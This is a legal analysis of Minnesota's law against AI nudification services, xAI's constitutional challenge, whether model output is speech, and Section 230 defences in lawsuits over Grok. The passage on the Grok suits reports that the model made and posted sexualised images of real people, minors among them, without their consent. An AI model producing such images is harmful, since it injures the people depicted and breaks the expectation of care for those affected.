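Minnesota's nudification law applies to whoever runs a service that generates a nude of a real person, not to the user who requests the image or the people who share it. Supporters of the law regard such a service as a dangerous tool, while opponents compare it to a camera or a printing press, tools that people use to express themselves. In July 2026 xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, to block the law, and *X.AI v. Ellison* is now the main case on the question.

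### What the law covers

The bill passed the Minnesota House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota endorsed it in *HF 1606* (2026), although the ACLU often goes to court for unpopular speakers.

The enacted text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, defines "nudify" in two parts. First, someone alters or generates an image or video so that it shows an intimate part that does not appear in the "original", meaning an unaltered picture or video of an identifiable individual. Second, the result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual. An individual is identifiable if they or anyone else can recognise them from the image, or if personal information appears with it,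 such as a name in a caption.

The Minnesota Legislature took its definition of "intimate part" from the state's sexual assault law. It covers the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast "of a human being" (*2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025). That list suits a law about touching people better than one about pictures, because an inner thigh is an ordinary sight on anyone in running shorts. The definition also does not require the part to be bare or the breast to be a woman's.

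The word "original" raises a different problem. The original is obvious if a user uploads a photograph, but there may be none if he only types an actress's name and asks for a nude. A court could hold that any clothed photograph of her counts as the original, or that the law covers only pictures made from a particular photograph.

Anyone who "owns or controls" a website, application, software, program or other service must not let a user access, download or use it to nudify an image, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise or promote such a service. The law therefore covers deployers, and developers who still own or control the software, but not users. A separate bill with the same definition would make it a crime to nudify another person's image, according to the Minnesota Legislature.

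The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Ten attempts at one picture could in principle cost the company $5 million. The penalties fund grants to organisations that help crime victims. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times her actual losses, punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. Either she or the defendant must live in Minnesota.

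The law exempts services that require "the technical skill of a user", which it defines as a substantial application of individual skill and judgement by a human creator who directs the output. The text never mentions AI, so this exemption separates a one-click generator from ordinary editing software.

Liability does not depend on whether the company knew about the picture, whether anyone shared it, or whether the person in it objected. The colleague could sue the company even if the man looked at the picture once and deleted it, but she would have no claim against him under this law. Read literally, the law would also let a woman sue a company for nudifying her photograph at her own request, although she would struggle to prove any loss.

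### The state's case that xAI is not speaking

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office treats Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, as a tool. In its complaint, xAI calls it a "tool" and a "product", and describes its output as "images and videos that users create". From this the office argues that xAI expresses no idea by offering the tool to everyone, so any free speech rights in the pictures belong to the users. It also argues that xAI cannot sue on the users' behalf, because xAI's rules forbid nudification and it has banned and even sued users who attempted it. On this view, xAI has no First Amendment claim, and the law only regulates which features a product may have.

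An image generator is a tool, but that proves little, since a printing press is one too. xAI relies on a 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The office replies that the newspaper in that case was itself a speaker. The distinction is fair, but if the state barred copy shops from reproducing any nude photograph, a court would be unlikely to treat the ban as just a rule about photocopiers, because it would plainly restrict customers' speech even though the shops say nothing of their own.

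The argument about conflicting interests works for users xAI has banned, but not for a user who can't get a lawful picture because xAI blocks everything close to illegal. No one will fine him, and he is unlikely to hire a lawyer over one image, so xAI has a much better reason to bring the case. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1988, when it let booksellers in Virginia assert their customers' rights. The office acknowledges that courts relax the usual rule when a law may restrict too much speech. It says xAI can't be trusted to argue the users' side forcefully enough, although xAI has argued it with some force so far.

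The office also makes a claim that is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company says nothing. xAI argues that a state has less reason to stop people from making an image than from sharing it. The office replies that Grok disseminates a nudified image when it makes one, because it delivers the image to the user who asked for it. If so, xAI distributes pictures as well as supplying a tool. The statute covers both activities, since it forbids companies from letting people download nudification software and from nudifying images for users. The comparison with lock picks fits downloadable software. A hosted service is more like an artist who works on commission, except that nobody at the company sees the work.

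### xAI's case that the law depends on the picture

xAI calls the law content-based, because its application depends on what an image shows. The same user can ask the same service for a realistic picture of the colleague at her desk, and the company has broken no rule. If the picture shows her inner thighs, it may owe half a million dollars.

The office says that the law's purpose is to prevent sexual victimisation, not to suppress ideas, and that nudity is not "inherently expressive". It also points out that the law treats nudified politicians and nudified pop stars alike. That shows the law does not favour a viewpoint, but a law can be content-based without favouring one. The phrase about nudity comes from a 2000 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a city's ban on public nudity, as applied to a strip club. A ban that applies only to pictures of bodies is harder to describe as a rule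 about conduct than a ban on appearing naked in person.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing xAI's appeal, has rejected similar arguments. In *Telescope Media Group v. Lucero* (2019), Minnesota argued that its discrimination law regulated the conduct of making wedding videos, but the court held that the videos were speech. In *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021), a Minnesota suburb had banned photographing children in its parks without a parent's consent. The court treated taking the pictures as part of speaking and held that the ban was content-based because officials had to look at a picture to see whether it showed a child. A person held the camera in both cases, so neither settles what happens when a model makes the image. But they make it unlikely that the court will treat the law as a simple product rule. The court also applied strict scrutiny in its 2014 decision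 on altered images of children.

xAI's other complaint is that the law covers too much. Its examples include a male politician as a shirtless strongman, images with no nudity in them, images that an adult has made of herself, and work with political, medical, artistic or religious value, for which the law has no exception.

The office says that anyone may still use software such as Photoshop to make the picture of a shirtless politician in a boxing ring, which implies that the law forbids making it with Grok. It also says that the law exempts all parody, because nobody would believe a parody. These two answers are hard to reconcile, and the claim about parody is not quite right. The statute's test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the chest is the politician's, and a viewer could easily believe that while laughing at the idea that he climbed into a boxing ring. Reading "breast"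 as excluding men's chests would be an easier solution. The office suggests that the federal court ask the Minnesota Supreme Court what "intimate part" means, and a narrow answer would dispose of several of xAI's examples.

To explain why the law covers pictures without nudity, the office contrasts a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a fully clothed man whom software depicts in one. It says the law covers only the picture of the clothed man, because people should decide how much of their bodies a picture shows. But the same rule makes a shop's website liable when a shopper uploads a photograph of herself to see how a bikini would look on her, even though she made that decision herself.

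**Consent.** The office replies that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. It borrows this reasoning from *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), where the court said that a teacher who may not break a DVD's lock can still show the class the film on an ordinary player. This is a reasonable answer under intermediate scrutiny, where it matters that other ways of speaking remain open. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why a ban with an exception for consent would not work as well as a complete ban.

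A good explanation is that a company cannot tell who is in an uploaded photograph, and a box marked "I have her permission" does not stop someone who lacks it. The office relies more on statistics. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told the legislature that 96 per cent of manipulated images in 2023 were non-consensual, sexually explicit and of women, and that fewer than half of the nudification apps in one study even asked about consent. These figures support the claim that consensual uses are a small minority. They are weaker evidence about a general image generator, because a picture that someone makes of herself and keeps to herself is unlikely to be counted.

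xAI's weakest point is also numerical, because a facial challenge depends on comparing the law's unconstitutional applications with its legitimate ones. xAI's complaint reports 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and 244 arrests in 2026, all of which suggest that the law has plenty of legitimate work to do. For lawful images it says only that there are "many". The colouring pages and restored family photographs that it describes do not help, because the law does not apply to them. It could instead have argued that the law is invalid as applied to particular lawful pictures, but the state has not yet penalised it for any.

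The two sides also disagree about whether a milder law would be enough. xAI points to existing laws against sharing such images, and the office compares relying on them to putting out buckets instead of stopping the leak. According to xAI's own evidence, it can switch off the nudification feature selectively, and the office concludes that the law is an example of "targeted blocking", which the Supreme Court has described as less restrictive than a ban. That phrase comes from a 2000 case about sexual programmes on cable television, in which each household could choose whether to have a channel blocked. Minnesota's law gives no one that choice, including the bikini shopper.

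### Code that opens a lock and code that makes a picture

The state's main authorities are cases about software, and they support it less fully than its brief suggests.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the publisher of a hacker magazine to take down a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The office quotes the court's statement that the program's functional capability "is not speech". But the court also held that computer code is speech and applied intermediate scrutiny to the order, so *Corley* does not support the claim that a software company has no First Amendment interest.

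The reason the order counted as content-neutral matters more for xAI. The film studios objected to what the program did to a disc, not to anything it expressed, and the program would have done the same to a musical or a war documentary. *Green*, which upheld the same copyright statute against a facial challenge, also involved a restriction on what a tool does, regardless of the content it unlocks. Selling a lock pick is no more expressive than burglary, even if the buyer uses it to break into a bookshop. An image generator, by contrast, makes pictures for people to look at, and Minnesota bans some of its uses and allows others according to what the picture shows. The law would allow the model to return the colleague's photograph with her clothes on.

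A decryption program also works without involving anyone's mind. A nudified picture does its harm when people see it, whether or not it persuades them of anything, so Easterbrook's argument about mental intermediation does not protect the man who sends it. But the harm still depends on what the picture depicts, so the analogy with unlocking a disc is loose.

The state has also cited *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, which the office summarises as holding that code for 3D-printed guns is not expressive. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion (Krause, 2026) was narrower. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the plaintiffs had not offered enough facts to show that theirs was expressive. In April the court declined to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026,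 *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August the losing side asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all "communicative computer code" or only code with further signs of expressiveness (Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation, 2026, *Petition and Appendix Volume 1 of 2*).

Even a broad ruling for New Jersey would not settle xAI's case. However the underlying code is classified, a printed-gun file produces a gun, which is not speech, while Grok's code produces images, which ordinarily are. A ruling that model weights are not expressive would help a state regulate the weights themselves, but Minnesota regulates services according to the images they produce.

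The office has better support in a state court's refusal in March 2026 to dismiss Minnesota's case against TikTok over addictive features. A feature that keeps teenagers scrolling works the same way whatever videos they watch, so a state can object to it without judging the videos. Minnesota could write a similar rule for image generators, such as one requiring companies to keep records that let victims find out who made a picture. That would be much easier to defend as a rule about a tool, although it would stop fewer pictures and raise privacy problems of its own.

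### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the case that comes closest to addressing whether a model's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued a company whose app lets people talk to AI characters, alleging that a chatbot had caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, it also argued that the suit threatened its users' right to receive speech.

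In May 2025 Conway refused to end the case early. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots). She thought the important question was how the chatbot resembled films or video games, and the company had not answered it. According to the Free Speech Center, she said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to make a better argument later.

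Minnesota cites *Garcia* to argue that an AI application can be a product, so a victim can sue over its defects. Conway said this only about claims over the app's design, which she kept separate from claims over the ideas it expressed. A nudification claim is about design in that a company chose to leave the feature on, but it is also about the picture, because the picture is what makes the feature a defect.

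Conway also held that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. If a court followed her, xAI could at least assert its users' rights, which Minnesota says it may not do.

Free-speech advocates criticized the decision. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called it unfortunate. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) asked to support an immediate appeal, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the question had profound implications for free speech. The parties have reportedly settled, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. If so, no appeals court will answer the question in that case. The trial judge's provisional view does not bind the Eighth Circuit or any other court.

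### Whose speech is the picture?

Two articles set out the main positions. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment should generally protect what AI models produce. They rely mainly on users' rights to speak using AI and to listen to it. They think the companies that create models may also have some claim, but they don't claim that the models themselves have rights. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that when a model answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights has communicated anything.

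Salib's argument is strongest against the claim that a model's output is the company's speech. Developers design general models to produce almost anything, including opinions that no one at the company has thought of or would accept. He compares the output to a child's remarks, which are not her parents' speech. A company can respond that it shapes the output by choosing the training data and setting limits on the model. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, although Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether that would still be true if an AI system made those choices.

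xAI has a particular problem with this argument. It says that its rules forbid nudified pictures and that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against them, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. It can hardly add that such pictures are its message. It could say that its message lies in where it draws the line, for instance in allowing the shirtless politician. But Grok's permissiveness may simply be a commercial decision, and a company does not usually turn a product feature into speech by having views about it.

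The user is a better candidate for the speaker. Someone who wants to mock a politician thinks of the joke, picks the target and describes the scene, and the model draws it. A newspaper editor who commissions a cartoon does much the same, and the paper is clearly expressing itself when it prints the result. Salib would say that asking a question does not make the answer yours. That is persuasive when a student asks a chatbot about the causes of a war, but less so when a user has specified what the image should show.

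Minnesota's exemption for skilled users is hard to reconcile with this. It lets someone who can use professional editing software publish the strongman picture, but stops an unskilled person with the same joke from asking Grok for it. Photographs taken on a phone are speech even though they require almost no skill. The office argues that automatic tools do far more harm than skilled editing, and its evidence is good. That gives a court a reason to find the restriction justified, but it does not show that the unskilled user was saying nothing.

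A man who uses an image generator to make a nude of his colleague therefore has a claim to be speaking too. He chose to have the image made, and once he sends it to his coworkers it is clearly his communication, whoever drew it. His act is then covered speech, but it is not protected, because the state can still justify punishing it, as several state supreme courts have held in cases involving real images.

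Before he sends the picture, he is its audience, and the argument shifts to the right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that Americans had a right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, without asking whether its foreign authors had any First Amendment rights. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson can therefore argue that listeners have rights even if the model has none. Like Bartholdi's version, this argument adds little support for protecting the nude. A critic of the analogy could also object that the propaganda had human authors who meant what they wrote.

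The remaining answer, Salib's, is that an output is nobody's speech. Taken alone, this would let a legislature ban generators from drawing the governor unflatteringly and say that it had silenced no one. Salib does not go that far, because he accepts that people who listen to AI or use it to produce their own speech have interests that deserve some protection, though less than a speaker's. His position is therefore closer to the other one than the titles suggest. The two positions differ mainly on how demanding a test the state must pass, and on whether that test starts from the company's output or the user's purpose.

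On either view, calling Grok Imagine a tool does not defeat the case against Minnesota's law. People use it to make expression, so the state should have to justify restricting it. The comparison with lock picks is best reserved for a service that only undresses people in images and advertises itself that way. A law limited to such services would raise few of the problems about politicians and swimwear.

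### What the courts have ruled so far

Judge Donovan Frank has refused three times to block the law, without saying whether it violates the First Amendment. On 31 July he denied a temporary order because xAI had asked for it only three days before the law took effect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *xAI TRO Order* (2026) says such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". On 4 September he denied a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted until the end of the case. xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, and Frank thought a company that feared irreparable harm would have moved faster, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply". eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’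 Law Already Changed Grok* noted that Grok's image tools had already changed for Minnesota users, which made the threatened harm look smaller.

AI Challenge Watch records that Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. A day or so after xAI appealed, there was no ruling on whether Grok is a tool. *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reports that within days he also refused to suspend the law during the appeal. The state has moved to dismiss the whole case, arguing that xAI has no right to sue and that the law is valid, but that motion is on hold.

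On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the law during the appeal, in the unexplained one-sentence order that Bot Mutiny reported.

The judges may have granted xAI's request without thinking the law unconstitutional. A court normally considers who is likely to win before it grants such a request, but it also considers the harm to each side, and penalties of $500,000 per use may have seemed serious enough on their own. In February, the same court refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI waited only three months, so the two rulings are consistent, but the court did not say in its order whether the shorter delay is why xAI succeeded.

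### How the law differs from the Indianapolis ordinance

Minnesota passed its law in the state where Dworkin and MacKinnon drafted the first ordinance. Although the differences between the two are larger than the similarities, both are civil laws that give an injured woman her own claim, and neither excuses a work because of its artistic merit.

| | Indianapolis ordinance | Minnesota law |
|---|---|---|
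| Test for the material | Explicit sexual subordination of women, with at least one listed feature | A realistic intimate part that the original image did not show |
| Viewpoint | Allowed explicit images of women as equals and banned images of them as inferiors | None |
| Consent | A signed contract or payment was no defence to a coercion claim, and consent did not matter for trafficking | Does not matter |
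| Person depicted | Could be fictional | Must be real and identifiable |
| Defendants | Makers, sellers, exhibitors, distributors, and people who forced pornography on others or attacked them | Owners and controllers of services, and anyone who advertises them |
| Knowledge | Needed for damages in trafficking claims | Not needed |
| Official enforcement | The city's equal opportunity board | The state attorney general |

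The most important difference between the Indianapolis ordinance and Minnesota's law is viewpoint. Easterbrook struck down the ordinance because it preferred one view of women, a flaw that no amount of evidence could have overcome. A nudified picture breaks Minnesota's law whether it flatters or humiliates the person shown, and whatever that person's sex or politics. xAI can argue that the law singles out a subject matter, but it would struggle to argue that the law favors a viewpoint, so the objection that defeated the ordinance does not apply.

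Both laws disregard consent. The drafters in 1983 distrusted evidence of consent because coercion could produce it. Minnesota's legislators did not have that worry about a woman who asks for a picture of herself. They left consent out because a company cannot verify it, or perhaps because they did not think about the bikini shopper. That omission is one of the weakest parts of the law because, as the experience of Indianapolis suggests, a law that covers willing people needs a justification beyond the injury to unwilling ones.

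Requiring an identifiable person makes the law much easier for the state to justify. Unlike a woman suing over trafficking, the colleague can point to a picture of herself, and so can each of the more than 80 women whom, according to legislative testimony, one man nudified. Courts are used to weighing injuries to particular people, and the state can show that these women were hurt without experiments on how pornography changes men's attitudes.

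The two laws are most alike in their choice of defendants. The ordinance let women sue the businesses that made and sold pornography, because suing each viewer was hopeless. Minnesota targets companies for the same practical reason and does not hold users liable. But a bookseller in Indianapolis would have had to read each book and decide whether it subordinated women, while a deployer has to decide only whether a picture adds a realistic intimate part to a real person. That question is far more definite, though a reliable automated check is still difficult to program.

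The legislature could correct most of the remaining faults in Minnesota's law without abandoning its purpose. It could require that the intimate part be bare, leave out men's chests, protect realistic satire on matters of public concern, and allow an exception where a company has good evidence that the person in the picture agreed. Indianapolis could not have corrected its definition this way, because the view of women that made it unconstitutional was also the reason for having it.

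## Who counts as the creator of a generated image

Section 230 may protect an American company from a lawsuit over a nudified picture even if the First Amendment doesn't. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous libel on its message boards, partly because it moderated them. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, whose main clause bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information supplied by "another information content provider". Someone who posts a libel on a forum is still liable for it, but the victim can't sue the forum as the publisher.

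The company that nudified the colleague's photograph can use this defence only if somebody else provided the picture. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing information. The man who asked for the nude probably qualifies, but if the company is partly responsible for creating the picture, it is a provider too, and the defence fails.

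The clause also protects users. A coworker who reposts the picture in an online group may have a better defence than the company because he didn't create it. In 2006 the California Supreme Court accepted this defence from a woman who had reposted someone else's allegedly libellous article.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors can use the TAKE IT DOWN Act against the man, the coworker or the company. Courts have generally limited this exception to prosecutions, so it does not help a woman who sues for damages. State prosecutors have no such exception. Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree about whether it covers a person's right to control the use of her face. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has held that it covers only federal rights such as copyright. The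 Third Circuit disagreed in 2021 and let a Philadelphia news presenter sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph.

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), which arose from thousands of suits over addictive social media, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, although lawyers usually call it an immunity. A company that raises the defence and loses therefore can't appeal as of right until the case is over, and it may have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial first.

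### When a tool contributes to the illegality

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps develop unlawful content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Without that limit, a literal reading of "in part" would make a website the co-author of any post whose spelling it corrected.

The site in that case matched people who wanted to share a home. It required them to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, which the plaintiffs said housing law forbade. The court refused to protect the site from claims over those questions and the answers it required. But it protected the site from claims over a blank box for further comments, because users decided for themselves what to write there.

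The judges also imagined an editor working on a post that says someone did not steal a painting. The editor keeps the defence if he corrects the spelling, but loses it if he deletes the word "not", because he has then created the libel himself.

Courts call a feature a neutral tool if it works the same way for lawful and unlawful content and adds nothing unlawful of its own. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother sued a website after her son died from drugs he bought through one of its groups. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a dating app matched an underage boy with men who assaulted him. Both plaintiffs lost because the companies' features only helped people find and talk to each other.

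### One judge, two rulings on Meta's advertising tools

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test to two similar frauds. Scammers had bought advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which real financial experts and celebrities appeared to recommend an investment group. People who clicked joined a WhatsApp group, where the scammers talked them into buying a Chinese penny stock and then sold their own shares at the inflated price.

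The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) were the impersonated professionals. The scammers' advertisements used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment adviser, with invented quotations. Someone posing as him urged a WhatsApp group to buy shares in a company that later lost about 90 per cent of its value within minutes. Suddeth argued that Meta had helped develop the advertisements because its algorithms showed them to the people most likely to respond. Seeborg rejected this because, by the plaintiffs' own account, only the scammers had decided to use Suddeth's face and invent his endorsement, and Meta had helped spread the advertisements.

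The judge also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that claims over the use of their likenesses fell under the intellectual property exception, because he had to follow the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of that exception. He gave them 21 days to file an amended complaint.

In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors who had lost money alleged that Meta's tools had helped to make the advertisements. A legal blog post, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), describes three of these tools. One chose among an advertiser's images and layouts, and another recombined the advertiser's pictures, text and buttons for each viewer. The third used generative AI to write new text and produce new images. When a Reuters reporter asked the third tool for an advertisement about earning 10 per cent a week, it produced several with that promise and others with lines he had not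 supplied, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta at this stage. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes him as saying that Meta's tools would not have written such lines without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". He let the claims for aiding fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment go ahead.

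The colleague's position looks more like that of Suddeth, who also complained that somebody had used his face in a false picture of him. But Suddeth lost because of what he alleged about Meta's tools. If he had alleged that Meta's AI produced the fake endorsement, he would have had the argument that worked in *Bouck*.

Neither ruling decided what Meta had done, because both came on motions to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Meta also had the burden of showing that Section 230 applied, so the investors needed only a plausible dispute about Meta's role. In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a different federal statute, which bars many state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made such statements. The securities statute would not affect a suit over a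 generated nude. The dismissal makes the Ninth Circuit less likely to review the March ruling, which binds no other judge.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that Seeborg should have treated the generator as a neutral tool, because its output depends on what the user types and it works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. This stretches neutrality too far. A ghostwriter who treats all clients alike still writes the libel that one of them orders. The website in *Dyroff*, by contrast, had not written any of the drug dealer's messages.

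Under the material-contribution test, a company counts as a creator of unlawful content only if what it adds helps make the content unlawful. A company that adds a sunset behind a user's libellous sentence, for example, hasn't contributed to the libel. Goldman's blog suggests a reading of *Bouck* in which Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model produces, which is probably too broad under this test.

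### Three requests for a picture

Suppose the man uploads the photograph of his clothed colleague and asks the service to make it "more exciting", and the model returns a nude, which he may not have wanted. The company's model added the only unlawful feature of the picture, much as Meta's tool generated the line about living paycheck to paycheck. The company would have a very weak Section 230 defence.

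If he asks outright for a realistic nude of her, the company has a better argument, because he chose the unlawful feature and the model carried out his instruction. *Bouck* helps the colleague less here, because Seeborg emphasised the language that the scammers had not supplied. Baran and colleagues read the ruling as concerning words or images that the algorithm itself selected.

But an advertiser can type a false promise that a tool then repeats word for word, while a man who types a request for a nude has not supplied a body. He gave the company only a photograph of a clothed woman and a sentence, both lawful to post. Lawyers for Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, a media founder who sued xAI in November 2026, argue in her complaint that a prompt "is a request for material; it is not the material itself". Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes this argument as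 central to her case. It is persuasive because the model made the realistic body that turns the picture into an intimate image, so the company is at least partly responsible for creating it. The man is responsible too, and the statute allows them to share responsibility.

The result changes if he uploads a real nude photograph that her former boyfriend gave him and asks the service to brighten it. The nudity was already in the photograph, and brightening it adds nothing unlawful. The company could fairly say that someone else provided the image.

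A more explicit request makes it easier for the company to argue that the user created the picture, but harder to deny that it knew what he wanted. Seeborg thought a jury might find that Meta knew about the fraud from the moment a scammer asked the tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns. A request to undress a woman in a photograph is at least as clear a warning. The weakness of this reasoning is that it does not require anyone at Meta to have read the request, and Goldman's blog criticises Seeborg for saying so little about when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge.

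How the company designed and sold the service also matters. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that xAI marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity and gave Grok published instructions to "assume good intent", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). If he can prove this, xAI will struggle to call Grok a neutral tool, even under the Katten lawyers' definition.

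If a picture is generated on X, X Corp. could argue that xAI made it and X merely hosted it, so the information came from "another" provider. That argument depends on a court treating the two companies as separate. Al-Khatahtbeh has sued both and alleges that X Corp. built Grok into its platform as its own feature. A rival social network where someone later reposts the picture would have a much simpler defence, because it had no part in making it.

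### The people suing over Grok

The first of the California class actions, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), began on 23 January in the federal court in San José. The lead plaintiff, from South Carolina, had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X. The next day she found that Grok had used it to make and post a picture of her in a revealing bikini. She feared that her employer or coworkers would see the picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Her lawyers allege that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made such pictures with that filtering.

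KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reported that three more people have joined her. An Ohio plaintiff found at least six altered images within two days, and a New Jersey man found two after posting a shirtless photograph. The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father, whom police had arrested on charges involving child sexual abuse material, used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. He did not share them on X, so her claim resembles the office example before the man sends anything. In the other three cases, Grok made and published the pictures in one step.

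In March, three Tennessee teenagers filed a second class action, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), alleging that users had turned real photographs of them into sexual abuse images with Grok. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified the case early as a possible test of Section 230. The teenagers' law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), said that xAI knowingly designed and profited from a generator of such images while refusing to adopt the preventive measures used by every other major AI company.

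The amended complaint added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which released models whose weights anyone can download. Lieff Cabraser alleges that Stability AI trained those models on abuse images and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies built nudification apps on them. Section 230 is an awkward fit because the claim concerns Stability AI's choice to train and release a model, and the company did not necessarily host anything or receive any request. Its lawyers may do better to argue that it is too far removed from the harm than that somebody else created the content.

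One of the added plaintiffs alleges that her stepfather used Grok on her photographs. Her lawyer says police told her he chose it because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models (Michigan Public, 2026). This account is second-hand and untested, but if true, it helps to show that the developer's choices affected what he could obtain.

In another proposed class action in California, a survivor alleges that xAI feeds Grok's sexual outputs back into its training data (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). A company that trained on the images its users generated would find it harder to argue that it only passed them along.

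Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January. She alleges that Grok created and posted nude pictures of her, including some based on photographs from her childhood. The judge refused her an immediate order against xAI and asked why the case should not move to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that her New York suit broke the terms of service she had accepted. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026)). In July the New York judge refused to pause the transfer while she asked an appeals court to block it.

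Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, filed the most recent of these suits. She alleges that several accounts asked Grok to sexualise a photograph of her in a hijab, and that Grok posted versions without the hijab, some showing her in lingerie. She says that when she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. She is suing under a California statute on fabricated sexual images, which sets damages of $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, and up to $250,000 where there was malice. She also claims that Grok is a defective product.

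The product claims are partly a way around Section 230. If the wrong is designing a service that undresses people, a judge need not treat the company as a publisher. But courts look at the substance of a claim. Seeborg applied Section 230 to Suddeth's consumer protection claims because they were really about a failure to stop other people's fraud. Virginia and Oregon, which sued under their consumer protection laws on 23 November, have stronger claims. Virginia alleges that X made false statements in January about changes meant to stop Grok from undressing real people, and those statements were X's own regardless of who made the pictures.

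None of the reported rulings in these suits has decided whether Section 230 applies. xAI has instead fought over procedure, and it has mostly lost in California. Judge P. Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs in the first class action stay anonymous because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In late September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

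Where a case is heard could affect who counts as the image's creator, because Texas is in the Fifth Circuit, whose judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's material-contribution test. xAI relies on a clause in X's terms that sends disputes to northern Texas, and it says three plaintiffs accepted the clause by clicking a "Got it" button. The clause covers only people with accounts, so it would not bind the colleague in the office example if she never used the service used to digitally undress her.

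### Can a company be the speaker but not the creator?

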